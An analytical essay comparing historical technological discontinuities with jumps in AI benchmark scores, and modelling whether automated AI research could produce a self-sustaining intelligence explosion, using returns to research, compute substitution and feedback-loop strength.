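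Nuclear weapons produced one of the largest jumps. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of its own weight. It rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years, then reached about 4,500 with the first nuclear weapons in 1945. The earlier rise was two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes about 11 more, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old rate. AI Impacts (2015) estimates about 7,000 years using fuller data. The jump is also large if the earlier trend is treated as linear, since a gain of 0.0015 a year would have taken three million years to reach 4,500.

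The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gradual progress can produce a sudden jump. A modified bomber made the crossing at an average of 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest passenger liner. AI Impacts equates the jump to 351 years of progress at the previous rate, which implies that ships had been gaining a little under a quarter of a knot a year. The Wright brothers' first plane, in 1903, flew at about 30 miles an hour, which would have put it only six years of progress ahead of the ships if it could have crossed an ocean. Later planes flew faster and farther, but until 1919 none could cover the roughly 1,600 miles required. When one finally did, the record jumped because it now reflected 16 years of gains in aircraft speed.

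Someone who followed aircraft could have seen this coming, and the next jump was even easier to foresee. The first intercontinental missile, which flew in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend in the speed of delivering weapons. But rocket speeds were rising faster than aircraft speeds well before then, and a ballistic missile has to travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic at all, because it coasts for most of its flight.

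### What the jumps had in common

Nuclear weapons combined several unusual conditions. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy, they needed a critical mass of material to work, and the Manhattan Project spent about $23 billion (in 2018 dollars) developing them. By the time anyone understood that they were possible, it was already worth trying to build them on a huge scale.

Other jumps had more ordinary causes. The steamship Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that large was a good idea. It never filled its holds. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War could fire a shell 25 miles up, when the previous record was about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Engineers could perhaps have built such a gun years earlier but had no reason to. The first Atlantic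 telegraph cable increased the speed of a short message by as much as 2,085 years of progress at the earlier rate. But it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have travelled faster by ship.

Each of these jumps is in a single feature of a product, and its makers may have improved that feature by making the others worse. AI Impacts studied 16 trends in single features, such as ship size, and found an average of two large steps in each. It found none in the six trends that came closest to measuring a product's overall performance. Nuclear weapons do not clearly count as a large step either when measured by cost.

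Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change in rate, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year until 1987, when a new ceramic put it 140 years ahead of that trend. Afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace offers this pattern as a quick observation that still needs checking.

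Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust step, but this share is a poor guide to technology in general because the researchers mostly picked trends in which they expected to find jumps. According to Discover, they also offered between $50 and $500 for good examples. They therefore treat the figure as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Four of the ten events come from the speed of Atlantic crossings, so the ten are not independent. The choice of measure is also biased, because anyone who knows about the atomic bomb will think of energy per weight, on which the bomb excelled. Poor records before 1800 may hide other jumps, which would make the figure too low.

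Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of ten years' progress. The best chess program was never more than about four years ahead of trend. AlexNet, the neural network that made deep learning famous by winning an image-recognition contest, was a few years ahead, but there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

### The first reasoning models, measured the same way

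The best candidate for a step in the era of chatbots is the arrival of reasoning models. In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 on June 20, 2024. On September 12, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, and the better of them, o1-mini, scored 136.4. The same calculation gives:

earlier rate = (130.0 − 125.8) / 1.27 years = 3.3 points a year

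predicted score = 130.0 + 0.23 years × 3.3 = 130.8

size of step = (136.4 − 130.8) / 3.3 = 1.7 years

o1-mini arrived about 20 months early by this calculation. That is probably an overestimate, because the calculation starts just after one unusually strong release and leaves out another. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the table dates to May 2024, scored 132.3.

| Earlier trend | Points a year | Score predicted for September 12, 2024 | Size of step |
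|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3 | 130.8 | 21 months |
| GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 131.2 | 13 months |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the earlier rate, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 131.8 | 7 months |
| GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5.4 | 134.0 | 5 months |

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for o1-mini runs from 130.8 to 138.0, and at the bottom of that range the model would be exactly on the slowest of these trends. *General capability*, a forum essay, makes the more basic objection that the spacing of scores on the index comes from modelling assumptions, much as with IQ, so a five-point gain in one part of the scale cannot be assumed to represent the same amount of ability as five points elsewhere. That objection also applies to any figure in years.

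Even the largest estimate is tiny beside the historical cases.

| Event | Measure | Size of step |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 years |
| Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 years |
| Non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 years |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 years |
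| First reasoning models, 2024 | ECI | 5 to 21 months |

This comparison somewhat understates AI's steps, because a step of a given size counts as fewer years of progress in a fast-moving field. On the slowest trend, a ten-year step in September 2024 would have required a score of about 164, ten points above the best model of the following year. Steps can also be compared by their share of total progress. Large, robust steps supplied an average of 14% of the progress across AI Impacts' trends, and 38% in the trends that had any. The index rose 28 points between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, and the September 2024 step supplied 2.5 to 5.7 of those points, or 9% to 20%. By this measure, reasoning models look like a respectable jump, but one that supplied well under half of the progress.

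### A faster slope since 2024

The change in slope matters more. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Oddly, April is five months before the first reasoning models came out. The method may explain the gap, since the test fits a single bend to the trend, and Epoch AI acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous. A sudden rise in September, when those models appeared, could also pull the estimated bend earlier.

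Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves, including a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, checked its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. They did this for the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write programs that learn to classify data.

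A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. This is a smaller version of the historical pattern, in which a jump comes with a new rate of progress. It isn't decisive evidence against a runaway, because several curves that keep bending upwards predicted nearly as well. It also doesn't isolate the cause, because developers expanded reinforcement learning and gave their models more computing power per answer over the same few months.

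WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not been training models for these conditions. It has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a change. But the three measures that did show acceleration all lean towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and the faster progress may not extend to other work.

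The index has not shown a second step since. It rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0. Much of that gain came early, when the full version of o1 reached 142.3 in December 2024. In September 2026 Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, a score of 167. A trend of 15 points a year from GPT-5 would have reached 166.1 by then, so Astra was about three weeks ahead of that trend.

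### ARC-AGI-3, and how much of the rise came from the harness

The same model's result on another test, ARC-AGI-3, looked like a leap. The test consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The nonprofit ARC Prize published the test in March 2026, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% on the same day with a different harness.

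The standard harness is deliberately plain and the same for every company's models. During a game, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. OpenAI runs its models this way in its own products.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
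|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no extra reasoning, Astra scored 34 points higher than its best result on the standard harness. More reasoning did not consistently help on the standard harness, where Astra did worse with low reasoning effort than with none.

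News reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two figures come from different harnesses, and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison. When both models used the standard harness, Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Changing Astra's harness added the remaining 37 points of the gap.

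That split depends on the order in which one makes the changes, because changing the harness had already raised Sol's score a good deal. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes an experiment on the public set of games. The official harness at the time discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and condensed long histories, the same model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the harness that gives the higher score, but a person who forgot all their thinking after each move would do badly at these games too, and the improved harness is closer to how people use the model.

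So the model did improve, whichever harness is used. ARC Prize calls Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities", but does not claim that it is AGI, because the games are closed worlds with fixed rules. The index is three weeks above trend, which is too little to suggest such a change. Both results can be right if small gains near one level of ability raise ARC-AGI-3 scores especially sharply.

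### How steady progress becomes an S-curve

AI models can become able to solve most of a test's problems at about the same time. Suppose ability on the ECI scale rises by 15 points a year, and the index's logistic formula, with a sharpness of 0.8 per point, gives the chance of solving each problem. Suppose also that one test's problems are all equally difficult, while another's have the same average difficulty but are spread evenly over 60 points.

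| Month | Ability, relative to the average problem | Score when all problems are equally hard | Score when difficulty varies widely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.5 | 0.2% | 38% |
| 3 | −3.75 | 5% | 44% |
| 6 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 3.75 | 95% | 56% |
| 12 | 7.5 | 99.8% | 63% |

Over the same year of steady improvement, scores on the first test rise from nearly zero to nearly full marks, while scores on the second rise 25 points. Test designers usually want problems that current models fail, so a new benchmark tends to resemble the first test and start with very low scores. It stops being useful once scores level off near the top.

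Converting a score p into ln(p / (1 − p)) undoes the curve, because the result rises in a straight line if ability does. ARC-AGI-3's standard scores of 0.50%, 30.16% and 62.7% become −5.3, −0.8 and 0.5. The first gain, by Opus 5, is 4.5 units in about four months, and the second, by Astra, is 1.4 units in about six weeks, so both are roughly one unit a month. Three scores from two companies are weak evidence, and the lowest is so near zero that a slightly different result would change the first rate. The official score also compares a model's number of moves with people's, so it isn't simply a share of problems solved.

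ARC Prize noticed one reason why the curve is steep. Once models grasp how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people do, which ARC Prize describes as a more binary pattern. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people even on games it could solve. A model's score therefore stays low while it only partly understands a game, then rises to almost the maximum once it works the game out.

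Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, rose almost as sharply. The best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% fourteen months later. Between those results, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43.

The correction mostly affects high scores. If a fifth of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model can score only about 80% until they are corrected. The correction explains little of the rise from low scores. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model that scored 5% overall would have solved under 9% of the rest. The converted scores are −2.9 and 3.7, a rise of about half a unit a month, which is slower than on ARC-AGI-3. Two points are too few to tell whether the rise was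 steady.

### Whether AI research will follow mathematics

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) describes AI's progress in mathematics as a preview of a much larger jump. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and could solve almost no problems from a school competition in 2024. They won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, and in September 2026 an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. Patel wrote in November 2026 that he expected superintelligence by 2030, whereas earlier that year he would have put it most of a decade away. He also wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away.

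An even more famous result came on November 20, a week after Patel's essay. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which software can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed that it passes. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that a week before the result, a forecast had put the solution in 2035.

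The ability behind these sudden results may have grown gradually. Patel's own timeline includes a weaker success at each stage. Epoch AI's mathematics index, which puts several tests on one scale and runs to spring 2026, shows a modest jump and a faster rate of improvement. Requiring a complete proof is also the strictest kind of exact scoring, because one false step invalidates the proof. A small gain in reliability per step can therefore produce a sudden run of complete proofs.

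Mathematics also resembles the Atlantic crossing. Only people could produce hard proofs, and they progressed slowly, while AI improved much faster from a lower level. AI's progress didn't appear in the list of solved problems until models could sustain an argument long enough to solve one. Several years of improvement then showed up in the list within months.

The list of successes is also a poor guide to how fast ability rose because it leaves out failed attempts. In October, OpenAI released 706 results at once, and Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, objects that it disclosed nothing about its failure rate. The success rate would be about 71% if the model had attempted 1,000 problems, but under 1% if it had attempted 100,000. People also contributed to some results. Alpöge writes that he guided the work to the right starting point before Claude outpaced him.

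Patel argues that the pattern would extend to AI research, where the persistent testing at which AI excels would be worth more than it is in mathematics. Mathematicians value new concepts more than a long list of settled conjectures, while AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. AI is also good at connecting existing ideas. Patel cites an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because other researchers had already found uses for attention, its central component.

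Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence so far that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. His answer is fair but incomplete, because someone had already chosen the problem, and mathematicians had agreed for a century on what would count as solving it. Cindy Wu, a critic on X, similarly argues that most of the work of making AGI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a system can pursue without gaming it.

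Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, replies that good measures exist, such as a model's loss on text it has not seen and how quickly it masters a new video game. Wu also doubts that AI can supply the right training data. Patel reports that a study he commissioned compared data and network designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better network designs did. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering and from synthetic text, which AI researchers can produce without being experts in any other subject.

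Loss is a solid measure for pre-training, but a checked result there is less conclusive than a mathematical proof verified in Lean. A training method that works better on small models can work worse on large ones, and finding out requires an expensive run. There is also reason for caution about the video-game measure, since Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 changed by 37 points when the harness changed.

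Mathematics is also an extreme case to generalise from. In an interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, Patel himself called it the field where AI was progressing fastest. Of Epoch AI's four measures, WeirdML is the closest to AI research. A model has to build a small learning system that works, and software can score the result. By Patel's argument, such tasks should suit AI, but as of April 2026, progress on WeirdML was still following a single straight line.

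## AI research done by AI as a self-reinforcing process

If AI becomes as good at AI research as it already is at mathematics, each new model could help build the next one sooner. The British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for such a process in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

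Good left out how much harder each improvement is than the last. Suppose a machine takes a year to design a successor that is 10% better, and the next three generations take two, four and eight years to do the same. Every machine designs a better one, as Good assumed, yet after 15 years the latest is only 46% better than the original. An explosion requires the machines' ability to find improvements to grow faster than the difficulty of finding them. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the key issue as returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further a mind improves by using its gains to improve itself.

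Research does tend to get harder. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required an ever-growing research effort. They therefore argue that fully automating AI research is not sufficient for an explosion. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stayed constant. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, which is the same as a runaway.

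### How long each doubling takes

A simple model shows what decides the outcome. Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that S doubles when a new method reaches the same ability with half the training compute. Let R be all the research done so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times S doubles when R doubles:

S = k · R^r

where k is a constant. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the company buys no more chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so research proceeds at a rate proportional to S. The time for each doubling follows in four steps.

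1. To double S, total research R has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it.
3. The AI does this research twice as fast as it did during the previous doubling.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the one before.

The table starts with a first doubling of 4 months.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
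|---|---|---|---|
| Research needed, relative to the previous doubling | 4 times | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| Time needed, relative to the previous doubling | 2 times | The same | 0.71 times |
| Second doubling | 8 months | 4 months | 2.8 months |
| Third doubling | 16 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Fourth doubling | 32 months | 4 months | 1.4 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 341 years | 40 months | 13 months |

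With r at 0.5, automated research fizzles out. With r at 1, growth is exponential, which can be fast or slow. CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest. The balance grows exponentially, but too slowly to be called a wealth explosion.

With r at 2, the doubling times form a series that never exceeds a fixed total:

4 + 2.8 + 2 + 1.4 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 14 months

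In the model, software becomes infinitely efficient after about 14 months. The first thousandfold gain takes just over 13 months, and the next takes less than two weeks. Some physical limit would have to stop this growth.

Progress can accelerate even while ideas get harder to find. Even at r = 2, each doubling takes 41% more research than the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also says that improvements can take increasing amounts of work yet arrive at shorter intervals. In this model, difficulty prevents a runaway only if it grows faster than the research effort, so that each doubling needs more than twice as much research as the last.

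The dividing line at r = 1 matters less than it seems over a limited stretch of progress. If the first doubling of software efficiency takes 4 months in each case, ten doublings take 58 months at r = 0.9, 40 at r = 1 and 31 at r = 1.1. Only the last is formally a runaway, but someone living through any of the three would mostly notice that software became about a thousand times as efficient within five years.

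### What would bring a runaway to an end

Every task requires some computation, so software efficiency has a limit, and that limit determines how much progress a runaway could produce. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by about 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, or 4.5 points per doubling. A thousandfold improvement in software efficiency, which is about ten doublings, would then add 45 points, equal to three years of progress at the recent rate of 15 points a year. If that were the limit, the runaway at r = 2 would produce those three years of progress in 13 months and then stop. If the limit were a millionfold, it would produce six years of progress in nearly the same time.

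Some parts of the software have known limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on a chip. If kernels already use 50% of the chip's capacity, better ones can at most double the speed. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again. Estimates of the overall limit are little more than informed speculation, because they rest partly on interviews in which people guessed how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain.

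Training time is another limit. Suppose every doubling requires a new training run, and no run can take less than a month. In the r = 2 example, the fifth doubling takes exactly a month. After that, the AI researchers would have their next improvement ready before the current model had finished training. Doublings would continue at one a month, and the first ten would take 16 months in total instead of 13. Developers could use efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but they would then give up some of the gain in ability. They could also improve the harness or train an existing model further instead of starting from scratch.

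Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each pass around the loop takes as a neglected factor, and concludes that growth towards infinity on a definite date is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Growth can remain finite on every date and still be faster than exponential, which would make it a runaway in every practical respect. For example, suppose that each generation takes a month and that successive generations multiply efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and 16. After four months, efficiency has risen 1,024-fold and its growth rate is still increasing.

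Some research also has to happen in sequence. If one experiment depends on the result of another, a thousand researchers cannot run both at once. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a July report for Epoch AI in which Phil Trammell argues that such limits on parallel work could delay a runaway even after AI has automated research. Researchers working in parallel also duplicate each other's efforts. The standard economic model of innovation allows for this by raising research labour to a power λ, often below 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times as much progress.

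*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay on the site Interconnects, predicts that this kind of waste will grow as companies add agents and compute. It revives Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's argument that understanding intelligence gets harder as science advances. AI researchers can also work faster than people, which partly answers this objection because speed helps with sequential work in a way that extra copies do not. According to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 essay on the economics blog Noahpinion, Dwarkesh Patel puts today's AI at about 10 times human speed. Because AI also works nights and weekends, he expects each automated researcher to do about 50 times as much in a week as a person.

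### Estimates of r

To estimate r, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year:

r = ln 3 / ln 3 = 1

This puts AI research exactly on the dividing line. The threefold growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 analysis of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The figure for research effort is based on estimates that the leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year and that the total number of AI chips grew 3.3-fold.

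The other estimates of efficiency growth they collect give very different values of r. The table shows r for each estimate, assuming research effort tripled every year.

| Efficiency gain per year | What the estimate covers | r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pre-training of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Pre-training of frontier models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pre-training, the figure used above | 1.0 |
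| 3.5 times | All of model development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of model development | 2.1 |

Published estimates of this quantity therefore imply anything from progress that soon slows to progress that keeps accelerating. Researchers cannot observe software efficiency directly, so they usually calculate it as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain, but companies have published little about the compute behind models released since 2024. Much of the improvement may also come from better training data, which might be harder to keep improving than algorithms, whether people or AI do the work.

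Research effort is also hard to measure. Companies report how many people they employ but seldom how many do research, and outsiders don't know how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI assistance. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has recently grown tenfold a year while efficiency has still only tripled each year, r is about 0.5.

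Historical software data can also mislead in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues report that earlier studies, including one by Epoch AI researchers in 2024 and one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson in 2025, found that software progress did not accelerate without an additional source of feedback. But in the model, this happens for any value of r if the number of researchers is constant, because each doubling takes more work and the work gets no faster. The finding therefore doesn't show what would happen once better software also supplied more researchers.

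Eth and Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will speed up at once. Whether it then speeds up further depends on whether feedback from better AI outweighs diminishing returns. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, models the initial speed-up separately from the returns to research, r. If r is below 1, progress would gradually slow even after a large initial speed-up, whereas if r is above 1, it would keep accelerating even after a small one.

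Davidson described the scale of that initial speed-up in *When AI starts writing itself*, an article on the news site Transformer. He thinks that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations today, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI systems of that standard. Researchers can only roughly estimate whether the feedback would then be strong enough. *the ai explosion might never happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes one analyst who gives about a 65% chance that software improvements alone would cause accelerating progress, and who doesn't expect it to last indefinitely.

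### Whether AI researchers can do without more chips

AI research consists largely of experiments, and experiments need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, while experiments used the rest. If a company suddenly had a hundred times as many researchers and no more chips, each researcher could run only a hundredth as many experiments. How much faster research would go then depends on whether better thinking can replace experiments.

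Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour and chips start out equally important, research effort is

effort = (½ · labour^ρ + ½ · chips^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of the product of labour and chips. The table shows how much research effort increases when labour grows and the chip supply stays fixed.

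| Increase in labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 10,000 times | 2.0 times | 100 times | 2,550 times |

With σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would only double the pace of research. With σ at 1, the pace would keep rising, but a runaway would need higher returns. If labour's share of the research effort is *a*, doubling S raises the pace of research by a factor of 2^a, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the one before. A runaway then requires r · a to exceed 1. If half the effort depends on chips, *a* is 0.5, and the earlier example with r = 2 has a steady doubling time of 4 months instead of a runaway.

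Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in 2025 from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. The more a company shifts from staff to chips when chips get cheaper, the easier it is to substitute one for the other. The September paper, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with seven others, describes that study's findings as inconclusive.

The best answer to the compute objection is that more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If developers can train a model of a given ability with a tenth of the compute, the same chips can train ten such models. A skilled researcher also learns more from each experiment and avoids the pointless ones. But this helps only if small experiments are good enough to test new ideas. If developers have to test each idea near the scale of their largest models, experiments will need more compute as those models grow. Cunningham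 and colleagues consider it unclear whether small experiments are enough.

There is some evidence that scale does matter. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research showing that most algorithmic progress so far has favoured large training runs. As an extreme illustration, they let capability C depend on algorithmic efficiency A and training compute T like this:

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose T stays at 1,000. Raising A from 100 to 1,000 raises capability tenfold, from 100,000 to a million. Raising A again to 10,000 adds nothing, because the company lacks the compute to make those algorithms useful. In that case, automated researchers could invent excellent methods and still have to wait for chips. However, progress may have favoured large runs only because companies kept buying more chips and looked for methods to suit them. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have good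 reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

AI companies could settle much of this with experiments, for example by giving randomly chosen teams more staff or more compute. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling only the researchers would bring nearly as much progress as doubling both, compute is not tightly limiting progress.

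A company can also use the money its AI earns to buy more chips. Cunningham and colleagues model this as an economic loop that adds to the research loop, so the two together could sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone. The economic loop would be slower, because factories and power stations take time to build. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* notes that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. That growth will become harder to sustain as spending takes up more of the economy. Local opposition is already an obstacle in the United States, where it led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

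### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues then put numbers on the loop. A gain in software efficiency raises a model's capability, the better model adds to the research effort, and the extra research improves the software again. The strength of the loop is the product of these links:

loop strength = r × (extra research per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency)

If the product is above 1, each gain produces a larger one, and progress accelerates by itself. With r at 1 and the last term at 6.5, this requires each ECI point to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its whole research effort 15% more productive.

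They compare this with a rough estimate of what has happened. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below the threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because staff time is only part of what research needs. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

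The table applies the same formula to several possible gains over those 16 points.

| Gain in research productivity | Gain per ECI point | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 17% | 1.0 |

A loop too weak for a runaway still speeds up progress. If a company keeps adding staff and other research inputs, and the loop has strength g, software progress eventually becomes about 1 / (1 − g) times as fast as it would be without AI's help. That is 2.3 times as fast at a strength of 0.56, 5 times at 0.8, and 10 times at 0.9. Progress would therefore speed up very noticeably well before g reached 1, and nothing abrupt would happen when it did.

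The calculation is too sensitive to its assumptions to show that the threshold is still far away. It averages the gain over 16 points, but AI became much more useful to researchers towards the end of that period. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points, each added about 19%, and the loop strength is now 1.1. The result is just as sensitive to r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is 2.1, and even the average gain of 9% per point gives a strength of 1.2. But with METR's lower figures in place of the fourfold gain, the loop would stay below the threshold under either change.

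Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge much of this uncertainty. They write that the return on capability has been rising, and that their model does not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a July note on an earlier version of the paper (METR, 2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the bottlenecks that might stop an acceleration, and say they can't rule out a rapid and long acceleration.

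A calculation for one company may also leave out some of the feedback, because companies learn from each other's models and papers. Suppose two companies each have an internal loop of strength 0.6, and each one's progress also feeds into the other's research with a strength of 0.5. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but their combined loop has a strength of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. Greater secrecy would weaken this effect.

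### Naam's case against a runaway

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a September 2026 guest post on Noahpinion, Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Under the central figures in the September paper, it would have to be less than twice as strong. Most of this gap could come from different assumptions about how much AI helps researchers. With a productivity gain of 1.4 to 2 times, the formula above implies that the loop would have to be 3.6 to 7.3 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

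Naam accepts that AI is improving itself in a limited sense. He distinguishes AI that makes human researchers more productive, AI that works increasingly autonomously but with diminishing returns, and AI that improves itself at an accelerating rate until it reaches superintelligence. He expects autonomous self-improvement eventually, but doubts that it would accelerate this way without a major conceptual breakthrough.

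He bases much of his case on how little research AI can do unaided. OpenAI's internal data show that, without human intervention, its models completed only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The length of task they completed 80% of the time was also no greater in July than from January to July as a whole. Anthropic's figures show that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research and development tasks but completed none entirely by itself. An autonomous research programme would have to link many such tasks over weeks or months.

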